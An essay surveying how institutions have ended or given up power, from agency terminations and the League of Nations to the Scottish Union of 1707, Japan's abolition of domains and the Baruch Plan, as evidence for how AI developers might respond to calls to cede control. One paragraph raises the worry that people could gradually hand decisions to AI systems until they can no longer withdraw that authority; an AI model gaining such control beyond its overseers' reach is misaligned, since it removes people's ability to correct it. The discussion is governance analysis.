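# When institutions have chosen to end or give up power, and what this predicts for AI

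## What it means for an institution to choose its own end

Wars destroy some institutions, and others run out of money or outlive their purpose. Some end, or lose part of their power, because the people in charge agreed to it. Parliaments have voted for political unions that abolished them, and states have transferred lawmaking powers to shared bodies. In 1946 the members of the League of Nations, which states had set up after the First World War to keep the peace, closed it and transferred several of its functions to the United Nations.

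A small number of companies and governments now steer the development of what may become transformative artificial intelligence (AI), meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Others may ask them to stop, share control or hand it over. They would then be incumbents, that is, people, groups or bodies that hold a power and would lose it. There is little evidence on how they might respond, and the behavior of earlier incumbents is part of it.

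Scholars have mostly expected institutions to survive. The political scientist Theodore Lowi wrote that once an American agency exists, "its resources favor its own survival", a line that Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, quotes as typical of a general belief that agencies never die. International organizations have the same reputation, which Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, traces to several theories. One is that governments keep a mediocre organization because they have already adapted to it and negotiating a new treaty body is expensive. Another is that after enough years, officials take the organization's rules for granted. Sociologists point to the staff, who have careers to protect and look for a new task when the original one is over, a pattern called "infinite goal succession". Only realists, who regard international bodies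 as tools of powerful states, expect them to fall when power shifts, and even realists allow for a delay.

But more than a third of the intergovernmental organizations founded since 1815 have ended, many of them by explicit decision. The theories suggest this could happen when a replacement costs less than maintaining the old body, or when the people who decide are not the people whose jobs are at risk.

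### Ways of ending

Dissolution is the formal ending of a body by its members or by whoever has authority over it. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, ended this way in 1991, and its activities stopped with it. In a succession, a new institution, the successor body, takes over the old one's functions. When the International Refugee Organization closed in 1952, the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Refugees continued many of its activities. A merger joins two bodies into one, as when two European organizations, one for rocket launchers and one for space research, became the European Space Agency in 1975.

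An institution can also end under a sunset clause, a rule set in advance that closes it on a given date unless someone renews it. The European Coal and Steel Community ended in 2002 because its founding treaty expired. An institution can also end through disuse, or desuetude, without anyone deciding to close it. After African governments founded the Organization of African Unity in 1963, the older Conference of Independent African States gradually fell out of use and disappeared.

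These endings differ in whether and when anyone chooses them. Members who dissolve a body decide at the end of its life, with offices and salaries at stake. Those who write a sunset clause decide at the beginning, before anyone has a post to defend, and later governments only have to let the date stand. When a body falls into disuse (desuetude), there may be no choice to explain.

Researchers disagree about what counts as the end of an organization. *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) reviewed twelve articles on the survival of public bodies and found incompatible definitions. Some researchers count even a change of name. By this definition, one organization ended and another began when the Dutch government renamed its air traffic control agency in 1998, even though the agency carried on working. Others count only outright abolition.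 Researchers who study politicians' control over the state tend to use broader definitions, and so record more endings, than those who study how agencies adapt.

The end of an institution is weak evidence that anyone has given up power. Lewis accepts that the US federal government rarely gives up an authority once it has legislated for it. The authority usually moves to another agency. In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress eliminated the Bureau of Mines, along with its staff and most of its functions. The National Biological Service also lost its independence, but most of its staff and work moved to the US Geological Survey. Both would appear on a list of closed agencies, but most of the work stopped only at the Bureau of Mines.

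### Ceding a power and lending it

An institution can also survive and give up only some of its powers. For a state, ceding sovereignty means giving the power to make certain binding decisions to a body it does not control alone. Sarooshi (2003), in *Some Preliminary Remarks on the Conferral by States of Powers*, complains that courts and commentators use "ceding", "transfer" and "delegation" interchangeably, although the legal consequences differ. One such consequence is whether the state can take the power back.

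Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, in *Delegation under anarchy*, define lending power, or delegation, as a conditional grant of authority, limited in time or scope, that the giver must be able to revoke. For example, the US Congress can let the president design environmental regulations and withdraw the permission if it dislikes the result. Being able to dismiss someone is not enough to make them an agent under this definition, so Congress's power to impeach a president does not make the president its agent.

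Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, drop the requirement that a grant be conditional and treat permanence as a scale. The scale runs from arrangements that a state can leave at once and renegotiate easily to ones where the rules forbid exit or circumstances make it infeasible. This is closer to how such arrangements work in practice, because a government has in effect ceded a power, rather than lent it, if recalling it would be ruinous, whatever the treaty calls the arrangement.

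It also matters who receives the power. In *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, Hooghe and Marks (2014) distinguish delegation to an international agent, such as a secretariat, from pooling, in which states decide together in a collective body. A state that pools power may lose its veto. In the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, for example, the conference of member states can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, so a member government cannot block a decision on its own.

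### Degrees of consent

"Voluntary" is a matter of degree. Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, describes four ways in which states come to compromise their independence:

- In a convention, such as a human rights accord, rulers accept outside scrutiny because they expect some gain, whatever other governments do.
- In a contract, rulers accept a limit on condition that the other signatories keep their side of the bargain.
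- In coercion, a stronger state makes a credible threat, which the weaker one might still resist.
- In imposition, the target is too weak to do anything but comply.

Krasner treats conventions and contracts as voluntary because they make at least one party better off and nobody worse off. His example of states limiting themselves by agreement is the treaties of the European Union. The Soviet Union imposed outside control without agreement when it installed communist governments in its satellite states after the Second World War.

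This test can miss some cases, though. Gruber argues in *Ruling the World* that a state can join an arrangement voluntarily and still lose by it. His examples are European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement. Suppose that several states can profitably go ahead without a reluctant neighbor. Once they do, the neighbor can't keep its old situation. It can either join on their terms or stay outside in a world they have changed. Gruber calls the ability to put a neighbor in this position "go-it-alone power". Joining may well be the neighbor's better option, and no one has threatened it, but it ends up worse off than it was before the scheme existed.

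Whether such a state "chose" its loss of power depends on the baseline. Joining left it better off than refusing would have, but worse off than it had been earlier. Consent can reasonably be graded by what the incumbent could expect if it refused. An assembly that votes to close when its treasury is empty gives up much less than one that could have continued for decades.

### Six questions for comparing cases

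The distinctions above reduce to six questions, which make it possible to compare a parliament with a regulator or a military alliance.

1. Who decided? The body's own members may have chosen its end, or somebody above them may have. Under President Eisenhower, the agriculture secretary, Ezra Taft Benson, abolished the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, whose cotton price forecasts had angered some members of Congress. That was Benson's choice rather than the bureau's.
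2. Could the body have carried on? This covers money, staff, legal authority and political support, and it is the best single check on how voluntary the ending was.
3. What took over its functions? When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created a Surface Transportation Board to do the remaining work.
4. What did those in charge keep? Their exit terms may include money, posts, seats in the successor body or immunity from prosecution. A leader with a good post in the successor body has lost less than the formal record suggests.
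5. Could anyone undo the step? The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African organization, stopped holding meetings in 1994 and resumed its activities in 2012. Restarting a body that its members have formally dissolved is harder.
6. Did a rival gain by it? An incumbent that steps back alone may only be moving power to a competitor. A contract in Krasner's sense deals with this by making each party's concession depend on the others'.

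On the fifth question, incumbents should find it easier to agree to a step that they can reverse, but other parties have less reason to trust such a step. Those parties want a credible commitment, a promise they can rely on because breaking it would be impossible or would harm whoever made it. The features that make a surrender of power worth having are therefore often the ones that make an incumbent reluctant to offer it.

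### Who steers AI, and what stepping aside would mean

Frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which develop the most capable AI models of their time, hold much of the direct control over the technology. Governments can regulate, fund or take over these companies, and could also run their own AI projects, alone or jointly.

Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the same three kinds of developer. In its scenario, one of them builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and progress then becomes very fast. The developer might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate all rivals. It could still give power back, for instance by publishing its models or passing them to political leaders, "but that would be the project's choice". Forethought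 calls the scenario speculative, and thinks a private company is the least likely of the three to reach such a position, because the company's own government starts with far more hard power, can monitor what it does and can step in by force. The state, rather than the company, may therefore end up deciding whether the company gives up power.

An AI company could choose obsolescence in several ways. It could stop training more capable models, which might or might not mean closing the business. It could merge its work into a competitor's, or share control by giving outsiders a vote or veto over what it builds and releases. Handing decisions to a public authority would go furthest, since the company would then only carry them out.

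A government can close its own program and also forbid companies under its jurisdiction to do the work. If it merged its program into a joint one, how much power it gave up would depend on whether the voting rules gave it a veto. Without one, it would cede some control rather than only share it. The joint project's founding agreement could include a sunset clause or a date for renegotiation, and the project could later pass its authority to a body with more members.

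Any of these incumbents could also hand decisions to AI systems. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described AGI as "a country of geniuses in a data center". *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on AI and the concentration of power, asks who would rule that country, the company that owns the data center or the AI itself. The essay raises the worry that people will find it hard to resist giving more control to systems smarter than they are, because of the economic or military advantages. By Hawkins and colleagues' definition, this is delegation only while people can withdraw the authority. If they lose that ability, they have ceded the power. This could happen without a vote or a clear date, which would make it more like desuetude than dissolution.

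### The selection problem

Famous cases of institutions giving up power are famous because the power changed hands. They cannot show how often incumbents keep it.

Research on public bodies has made the opposite error. Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study compared the American agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. His data omitted any agency that opened and closed between those dates, so, as Lewis points out, the sample favored durable agencies. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni similarly complains that the large literature on why NATO outlived the Cold War contains few comparisons with alliances that broke up once the threat to them had faded.

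A collection of only the famous cases in which institutions gave up power leaves out the rulers who turned down a settlement and the assemblies that voted to continue. This omission weakens conclusions about why institutions give up power, as well as how often they do. For example, even if the incumbents in every well-known case received generous exit terms, we couldn't conclude from those cases that generous terms work, because other incumbents may have rejected equally good offers.

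A single case is enough to prove that a kind of surrender is possible, and its order of events can show who put pressure on whom. Estimating how common such surrenders are requires a list compiled without regard to outcome, such as every agency founded in a given period. Even then, a high rate of endings would not show that many incumbents stepped aside by choice, because Lewis found that one of the main causes of an agency's end was its opponents coming to power.

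## Rulers paid to step down: Scotland in 1707 and Japan from 1869 to 1876

In 1707 the Scottish Parliament voted for a union with England that abolished it. Between 1869 and 1876 Japan's hereditary lords gave up their domains, and the warriors who served them lost their guaranteed incomes. All three groups received some compensation, but each also faced a stronger party that could have punished a refusal, so it is hard to tell how much the compensation achieved.

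### Scotland before the vote

Scotland and England had shared a monarch since 1603 but kept separate parliaments. In 1695 the Scottish Parliament chartered the Company of Scotland to trade overseas, and in 1698 the company sent settlers to Darien, on the isthmus of Panama. King William wanted peace with Spain and forbade English colonies in the area to help them. Hunger, fever and Spanish troops had ended the colony by 1700. Scottish Archives for Schools' *The Failure of Darien* puts the losses at over 2,000 lives and a quarter of Scotland's liquid capital.

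Queen Anne, William's successor, had no surviving children, and the English Parliament had, without consulting the Scots, chosen the German house of Hanover to follow her. The Scottish Parliament replied with the Act of Security of 1704, which let it pick a different monarch unless Scotland got freedom of trade and other guarantees. England was at war with France and did not want a French ally on its northern border.

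In February 1705 the English Parliament retaliated with the Alien Act. According to Scottish Archives for Schools' *Relations Worsen*, England would stop buying Scottish cattle, sheep, coal and linen unless the Scots opened talks on union by December. Scots would also count as foreigners, unable to inherit land in England, until their parliament accepted the Hanoverian succession.

Commissioners from Scotland and England agreed the terms of union in London in 1706. On January 16, 1707, the Scottish Parliament approved the treaty by 110 votes to 67, with 46 members absent or abstaining.

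### What the members got

The treaty gave Scotland 16 peers and 45 elected members at Westminster, far fewer than had sat in Edinburgh. Opponents of the Union wanted a general election to fill the 45 seats, but the outgoing parliament chose the first members from its own ranks. According to History of Parliament's *England, Scotland and the Treaty of Union, 1706-08* (2026), this was to avoid the risk that Scotland's small electorate would elect an anti-Union majority. Nearly all the peers and commoners chosen had supported the Union, so some of those who voted to close the Scottish parliament went straight to Westminster. Promises of future office played a similar part in Spain in 1976.

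England also paid a lump sum of £398,085 10s, known as the Equivalent. Formally, it compensated Scotland for taking on a share of England's national debt. Much of it was for Darien shareholders and for people the Scottish government owed salaries or pensions. The roughly 3,000 shareholders, whose shares had been worthless for years, got back their full investment plus 42 percent interest, according to the London Review of Books' essay on *The Price of Scotland*, Douglas Watt's history of the scheme. The company's directors and investors were first in line for payment, and unpaid pensioners such as wounded soldiers were last. A crowd stoned the wagons carrying the money when they reached Edinburgh in August 1707.

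A much smaller sum, £20,000, caused more scandal. The English treasury secretly lent it to the Scottish government in 1706, supposedly to pay overdue salaries. George Lockhart, a member of the Scottish Parliament, lists the recipients in *The Lockhart Papers*. He was a bitter enemy of the Union, but his list came from sworn evidence to an official inquiry in 1711. Several recipients had no arrears to claim. Others later collected their arrears in full from the Equivalent, so they were paid the same salary twice. The Scottish ministers had also asked London to keep the loan secret.

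The list is weaker evidence that the money changed votes. More than half of the money, £12,325, went to the Duke of Queensberry, the queen's commissioner, who had no vote. The Duke of Atholl took £1,000 and still opposed the Union. Lockhart dismissed Atholl as an exception, pointing out that everyone else on the list had supported the Union. But many of them may have intended to do so before they received any money.

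### Bribery, interest or conviction

Macinnes (1989), in *Treaty of Union*, tested these explanations against a database of all 230 members and 30 recorded votes. No party had a majority. The Court party, which followed the queen's ministers, had 103 active members and needed the votes of the 27 in the Squadrone Volante, a group that had come to support the Union. Scottish Archives for Schools' *The Union Achieved* adds that many of the Squadrone had lost money at Darien, and that they had been promised control over the compensation.

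In Macinnes's view the £20,000 served less to convert opponents than to keep existing supporters in line, and Queensberry spent part of his share on spies and agents provocateurs. He also found 39 members who voted steadily for the Union, in more than 20 divisions each, without any inducement that he could trace. Even if all 39 acted on principle, they supplied only about a third of the votes for ratification. And the inducements in his database were offices and payments of arrears, so some of the 39 may have had Darien shares to redeem. (Macinnes counts 89 votes against ratification rather than the official 67, though the number in favor is the same.)

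The case for financial self-interest rests mainly on the Equivalent. Watt thinks it was decisive. McLean (2020), in *Understanding the Union*, calls it "a combination of Marshall Plan and massive bribe", and accepts that it helped some members change sides. But when he and a colleague compared members' votes with their shareholdings, those who switched to supporting the Union were not significantly more likely to own Darien stock. If the refund had been decisive, shareholders should have been more likely to switch. The result doesn't rule out a wider effect, since members had relatives and clients who were also waiting for money.

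Trade was another possible motive. The article opening English and colonial markets to Scots passed by 154 votes to 19, the largest majority for any article. The vote shows that members liked free trade, but an opponent of the Union could vote for the article and still reject the treaty. The body representing Scotland's trading towns petitioned against the Union because it expected English taxes to outweigh the gains. The historian P. W. J. Riley concluded that trade had almost no influence on the outcome.

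Other historians give more weight to the politicians' beliefs. According to *Persistence, Principle and Patriotism in the Making of the Union of 1707* (2007), almost half of the members had also sat in the parliament that met after the revolution of 1688–89, and most of those supported union. Whatley's *An expert guide to the Union of 1707* (2014) describes many of the Union's leading advocates as moderate Presbyterians who had suffered under the Stuart kings and wanted protection against their return. These members had reasons to favor union long before anyone offered them money.

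Conviction explains the timing less well. *Why Did the Scottish Parliament Accept the Treaty of Union?* (Scott, 2005) points out that the same parliament, with the same members, had passed the Act of Security only three years before. Scott thinks fear of invasion changed their minds. An English minister had hinted at military action as early as 1703, and England moved troops to the border while the Scots debated the treaty. Sir John Clerk, one of the Scottish negotiators, later wrote that England would "never allow us to grow rich and powerful in a separate state". Clerk spent much of his life justifying his part in the Union, and necessity was a convenient excuse, but the evidence of the troop movements does not depend on his word.

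The Act of Security can also be read as a bargaining move. The Scots brought England into negotiations by threatening to choose a separate king, and some of those who voted for the act may have wanted better terms rather than independence. The Earl of Roxburghe, a member of the Squadrone, predicted that his colleagues' motives would be "Trade with most, Hanover with some, ease and security with others". This mix of motives fits the evidence better than any single cause. Without pressure from England there might have been no treaty, and the payments and seats probably helped to hold a coalition together in a parliament where no party had a majority.

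Voters had little say in the Union. Fifteen of the 33 counties and 21 of the 67 royal burghs petitioned against it, and none petitioned for it. Macinnes found no member who changed how he voted after a petition from his own constituents.

### Japan's lords return their domains

In 1868 a group of samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, overthrew the shogun, the country's military ruler, and formed a government in the name of the young Emperor Meiji. About 260 lords, or daimyo, still ran their own domains, with their own soldiers and paper money.

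The lords gave these up in two steps. In 1869 they returned the registers of their land and people to the emperor. They lost little at first, because the government made them governors of the same territories and let them keep a share of the revenue as personal income. They also kept their troops, according to the short history *Haihan-chiken* (2011). But they had conceded that the land belonged to the emperor and that they governed it as his officials.

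The second step was much more abrupt. Yamagata Aritomo, a leading figure in the new army, believed that Japan could not defend itself against Britain, Russia and the United States while its forces belonged to separate domains. He persuaded Saigō Takamori, a celebrated samurai from the Satsuma domain, to command a new Imperial Guard of several thousand men, which the government assembled in Tokyo in April 1871. On August 29 the government summoned the lords in the city and told them that their domains no longer existed. Even senior ministers had learned of the plan only two days earlier, according to *Exploring Japanese History*, a Nippon.com series.

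The lords had no vote, but they got good terms. The state promised them generous stipends, took over their domains' debts and agreed to exchange domain paper money for national currency at face value, according to WordDisk's *Abolition of the han system*. The debt relief mattered a great deal because the domains spent an average of 115 percent of their revenue each year between 1868 and 1871, according to Samurai Archives' *Abolition of the han*. The governors of four domains (Tottori, Owari, Kumamoto and Tokushima) had asked for abolition before the decree. A lord with an insolvent domain may have been better off with a stipend and without the domain's debts.

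In return, the lords lost their posts and had to live in Tokyo, away from the men who might have fought for them.

### The samurai get less, and revolt

The samurai had more to fear from the change, because their stipends had come from the domains and most had no other income. William Griffis, an American, was teaching in the castle town of Fukui when the decree arrived. In a passage that Far Outliers (2021) reprints, he recalled "consternation, suppressed wrath, fears and forebodings" in the government office, and said he heard men talk of killing the emperor's representative in the town.

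The central government took over the stipends and soon found it could not afford them. In 1876 it forced the recipients, including the lords, to exchange their stipends for government bonds. The lords' stipends had been so large that the interest on their bonds still made many of them rich. An ordinary samurai's bonds usually paid less than his old stipend, which had often been small already.

The following year samurai in Satsuma rebelled under Saigō, who had commanded the Imperial Guard when the government abolished the domains. The government's new conscript army defeated them within months. The rebels had grievances besides money. Conscription had ended the samurai's special claim to military service, and the government had banned them from wearing swords in public. Better terms on the bonds would not have restored their rank or occupation. Still, the lords, who had lost the most power,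 did not lead the revolt.

Part of the reason may be that the government could afford to be generous to about 260 lords but not to hundreds of thousands of samurai. It also had more reason to satisfy the lords in 1871, when they still had troops, than to satisfy the samurai in 1876, when it had its own army.

### The six questions, and the part played by force

| Question | Scotland | Japan's domains |
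|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | The parliament, by majority vote | The lords, at least formally, in 1869; a few ministers in 1871 |
| Could it have carried on? | Yes, but with English trade bans and perhaps an invasion | Many were deep in debt, and the Imperial Guard made resistance dangerous |
| What took over? | The Parliament of Great Britain | Prefectures under the central government |
| What did those in charge keep? | 61 seats, old investments and salaries, Scotland's own courts and church | Stipends without the debts, but no office |
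| Could anyone undo it? | Only with English votes, since Scots were a small minority at Westminster | Perhaps after 1869, while the lords had troops; hardly after 1871 |
| Did a rival gain? | England secured its border and the royal succession | No rival lord did, because all the domains ended together; the central government did |

The English government's offers had to win votes, because it needed a majority in the Scottish Parliament and had good reason to avoid a second war while it was fighting France. The Japanese government, by contrast, did not ask for the lords' agreement in 1871. Its stipends gave them a reason to accept a decision it had already made. In Krasner's terms, the Union was somewhere between a contract and coercion, while the decree of 1871 was close to imposition.

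We can't tell from either case whether money alone would have been enough. The closest test is the four Japanese governors who asked for their domains to be abolished before the decree, but they already lived under a government that had won a civil war, and they probably had debts to escape. No lord whose domain was solvent and who faced no threat had to choose between his stipend and his power. In Scotland, members of parliament who disliked the Union could not simply keep the old arrangement, because the Alien Act had threatened Scotland with penalties for doing so.

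The payments also went mainly to people who could obstruct the change. Many others were left worse off, and the later unrest came largely from them. McLean treats the risings of 1708, 1715 and 1745 in favor of the exiled Stuarts as a symptom of the Union's unpopularity, and thinks Scotland accepted the Union only after 1746.

Some of the promises did not last, either. The treaty had guaranteed the government of the Scottish church "in all succeeding Generations", which helped to end the church's opposition to the Union. In 1712 the new parliament gave landowners back the right to appoint ministers, against the votes of most Scottish members. McLean considers this a plain breach, and the Scots no longer had their own parliament to resist it. Japan's lords likewise had no troops left when the government replaced their stipends with bonds. The Darien shareholders took their money soon after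 the Union, so they did not have to rely on anyone's goodwill for long. Neither did the Soviet officials who took over state assets as their own system collapsed.

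## 1946: the League of Nations closes and the plan to share atomic control fails

In Scotland and Japan, a stronger party could have punished those who refused to give up power. Nobody could do that to the United States in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. It offered to give them up and to place the most dangerous parts of the atomic industry under an international authority, but the talks had reached deadlock by the end of the year. The League of Nations closed the same year, with little resistance.

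### The League's members start again

The League's members were supposed to act together against any aggressor, but in the 1930s they repeatedly failed to. Japan withdrew over its conflict with China in Manchuria, Germany left in 1933, and Italy left in 1937 after the League sided with Ethiopia against it. In 1939 the League expelled the Soviet Union for invading Finland. The United States had never joined, because its Senate did not ratify the Treaty of Versailles.

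This record did not make the League's closure inevitable. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) examines why the usual obstacles to closure, the cost of a replacement and staff resistance, did not prevent it.

Governments accepted the drawbacks of creating a new body mainly because two of the war's biggest winners were outside the League. The Soviet Union was openly hostile to the League, which had expelled it, and reviving the League would have meant asking the US Senate to approve a membership it had already rejected. A new charter could bring in both countries, and it also spared the United Nations the League's reputation for failure.

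The League's staff were too weak to resist its closure. Joseph Avenol, the secretary-general, did little to defend the League even before the war. On the day in 1938 that Germany annexed Austria, he was planting trees on the lawn of its headquarters. By mid-1940 the war had cut Geneva off. Avenol resigned, and his deputy, Sean Lester, stayed on with a much smaller staff while other officials moved to Princeton, Montreal, London and Washington. Lester wanted to keep part of the League running in Geneva until peace came, and in 1944 some of his colleagues drafted a report to improve its image. But they had little money and no support from neutral Switzerland. When League officials arrived at the San Francisco conference that founded the United Nations in 1945, nobody had assigned them seats.

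At the League's last Assembly, in Geneva, the British statesman Robert Cecil said, "The League is dead, long live the United Nations." The United Nations took over the League's buildings, furniture, books, archives and some of its capital. About 200 League officials went to work for the new organization, which modeled its Economic and Social Council on a League report from 1939.

The governments that closed the League gave up very little. They could take part in its successor, the United Nations, where Britain and France, the League's leading members, had permanent seats and a veto on the Security Council. The League could perhaps have continued, but it had lost most of its influence years before. Its end shows that governments will replace a discredited institution if the replacement suits them better, but it is much weaker evidence that they will surrender a power that still works.

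### A refugee agency closes on schedule

The International Refugee Organization was doing its job reasonably well when it closed. The United Nations set it up in 1946 as a temporary agency for refugees and displaced people in Europe. It helped about 1.5 million of them, spent around $400 million in less than five years and had nearly 2,900 international staff in 1949.

Unlike many temporary agencies of its size, the organization did not find new work, partly because the United States paid more than half of its budget and wanted it closed. The number of refugees in Western Europe was falling, and as the Cold War set in, American officials did not want to give more responsibility to the United Nations, where the Soviet Union had a strong position. The organization's main assets were refugee camps in Europe, which were of little use to refugees elsewhere.

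Dijkstra and Debre found little sign that the staff tried to save the organization. Staff members spent its last months handing over their responsibilities, mainly to host governments such as France and Germany. By the end of 1951 only 677 officials remained, and the organization closed in 1952.

Refugees still needed help after the old organization closed, and the United States could not stop other governments from creating the UN High Commissioner for Refugees. The closure delayed the growth of a permanent body. The new office started with a budget of $300,000, compared with more than $150 million for the old organization's operations, but it soon expanded.

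In both of these cases, governments made the decision and officials bore most of the loss. With the atomic bomb, the government making the decision would itself have lost the power.

### An authority to own the dangerous work

American officials began discussing shared control of atomic energy before they had a working bomb. In September 1944 two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. A year later the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, urged the cabinet to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, suggest that it may have helped that Stimson was about to retire, because he could leave a legacy at little personal risk. They advise seeking officials near the end of their careers to sponsor idealistic policies.

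In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to work out a system of control. To prepare the American position, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants: the head of a public power agency, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives (Lilienthal, Barnard and colleagues, 1946). Their proposal, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, appeared in March and became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

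The consultants did not believe that inspection would be enough while countries ran their own atomic plants. They wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the uranium mines and refineries and carry out every activity that could lead to a bomb. Countries could still run power stations and do peaceful research under license. A hidden mine or refinery would then be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for.

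The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no single country would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its own facilities in stages and its bombs last.

Some parts of the plan were weak. The consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by adding another isotope to make it useless for bombs, but this does not work reliably. They also left open whether the authority would destroy the existing bombs or keep them for the United Nations. Zaidi and Dafoe think this vagueness was probably deliberate, since each option had supporters.

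### Baruch's offer and Gromyko's reply

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. On June 14, 1946, Baruch told the Commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (*The Baruch Plan*, 1946). H. V. Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, relayed the terms in a cable, *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*. Once a system of control was working, including punishments for violations, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its technical knowledge with a new international authority.

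OSTI's *International control*, part of a US government history of the bomb, identifies enforcement as Baruch's one major change to the earlier plan. He wanted violators to be punished without fail, with no country able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. Zaidi and Dafoe find other important changes. Baruch left more of the mining and refining to private industry and asked for a survey of Soviet resources as a first step.

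Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Two committees under the Security Council would then organize the exchange of information and monitor compliance.

| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of resources, including the Soviet Union's | A treaty banning atomic weapons |
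| When the United States gives up its bombs | At the end, once control works | Within three months |
| Who runs dangerous activities | An international authority | No transfer to an authority |
| Punishment | Set by the treaty, with no veto | Set by each country's own laws, with the veto kept |
| Who is exposed if the process stops halfway | The Soviet Union, which has revealed its resources | The United States, which has destroyed its bombs |

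The public argument was largely about the veto. Several prominent Americans thought Baruch was wrong to make an issue of it. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to act against it, including by declaring war, whatever happened in the Security Council. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto had little strategic value, and think Baruch had stressed it so much at home that he left himself little room to compromise.

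The Soviet Union had a better reason to care about the veto. The United States and its allies dominated the Security Council, and Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected the United States to control any international authority in practice. Without a veto, the Soviet Union would have pooled its power in a body where it could expect to be outvoted.

### Who moves first

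The deeper disagreement was over whether inspection or disarmament should come first. The United States would not give up its bombs before inspection, because it could not otherwise know whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Most American soldiers had also gone home, and many officials saw the bomb as Western Europe's main protection against the Soviet army.

The Soviet Union would not admit inspectors before the United States disarmed. Inspections would have revealed the locations of Soviet mines and plants while the United States still had atomic bombs and could attack them. Stalin opposed foreign inspectors in any case, and greater openness might have threatened his regime.

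Problems like this are usually handled in stages, with each side giving up a little and checking on the other before going further. This works best when neither side would be much worse off if the process stopped early, but here the concessions were too different. A country that had paused bomb production could resume it, while one that had revealed where its uranium was could not undo the disclosure.

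Wallace compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have withdrawn after the survey, having given up very little. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, similarly complained that the United States could continue to make bombs for most of the transition.

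The sequence Gromyko proposed was just as lopsided. Three months after the treaty took effect, the United States would have had no bombs, while the Soviet Union might still have had secret atomic plants.

A better timetable might not have helped. Zaidi and Dafoe draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring must reveal enough to reassure one side without revealing so much that it endangers the other. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a scheme that would have done both in 1946. The consultants' idea of spreading plants among countries might have made a breakdown less dangerous, but only after the plants were built, and the United States already had bombs.

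### The vote and the deadlock

The Commission discussed the subject for 28 weeks, in 82 meetings by Time magazine's count. Kihss (1946), in *1946: Creating the Postwar World*, dates the vote to December 30. The Australian delegation to the United Nations reported that Poland tried to stall that day, Australia suggested the opponents might abstain, and the United States pressed for a decision after lunch. Ten members voted for a report that included Baruch's rule on the veto, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

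After the vote, the report still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In March 1947 the Council sent the question back to the negotiators. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, traces the talks through a third report in May 1948, in which the negotiators admitted a stalemate. In November 1948 the General Assembly backed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped that November.

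In October 1949, a UN committee concluded that the majority, unlike the Soviet Union, had put world security above sovereignty, according to a chronology published by the human rights group ICAAD. This comparison is too generous to the majority, because nine of the ten countries that voted for the plan in 1946 had no atomic bombs to give up, and the United States would have kept its bombs until the last stage.

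### Was the offer sincere?

The consultants who wrote the original plan seem to have believed in it, but Zaidi and Dafoe are less sure that Truman and Baruch did. Truman was interested enough to let the proposal go forward but lost interest by mid-1946, when he decided that concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy. Baruch's team regarded its plan as the most the United States could safely offer and preferred no deal to a weaker one. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute to the historian Shane Maddock the harsher view that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda.

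The United States kept producing atomic bombs during the talks. Y-12, a uranium plant in Tennessee, was running at full capacity, according to its own history. The American offer had always been to stop production only once international control was working, so continued production doesn't prove the offer was insincere.

Overconfidence probably mattered too. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it took less than four. Secrecy made such errors hard to correct and even kept American planners from knowing how many bombs their own country had. A war plan from January 1946 assumed 196 when there were about seven. Many American officials thought they would stay ahead for twenty years, and incumbents who expect that have little reason to bargain away their lead.

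Soviet sincerity is at least as doubtful. Stalin had started a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945. The cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show the Soviet position shifting somewhat in late 1946. Skobel'tsyn warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose all verification, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. The Wilson Center does not take this as evidence that he wanted an agreement. He also had reason to deny the United States any political benefit from its atomic monopoly, and for that he needed a respectable alternative to Baruch's plan. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb.

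The failure of the talks does not show whether either government was sincere. Even if the American government truly wanted to disarm, it would have preferred to see inspections first. The Soviet government could have truly wanted a ban and still been afraid to admit inspectors while its rival had bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks failed for enough reasons that better policymaking alone would not have produced a deal. A deal would have required very different circumstances, such as a rough balance of military power or a Soviet Union willing to accept a junior role.

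### What AI researchers take from it

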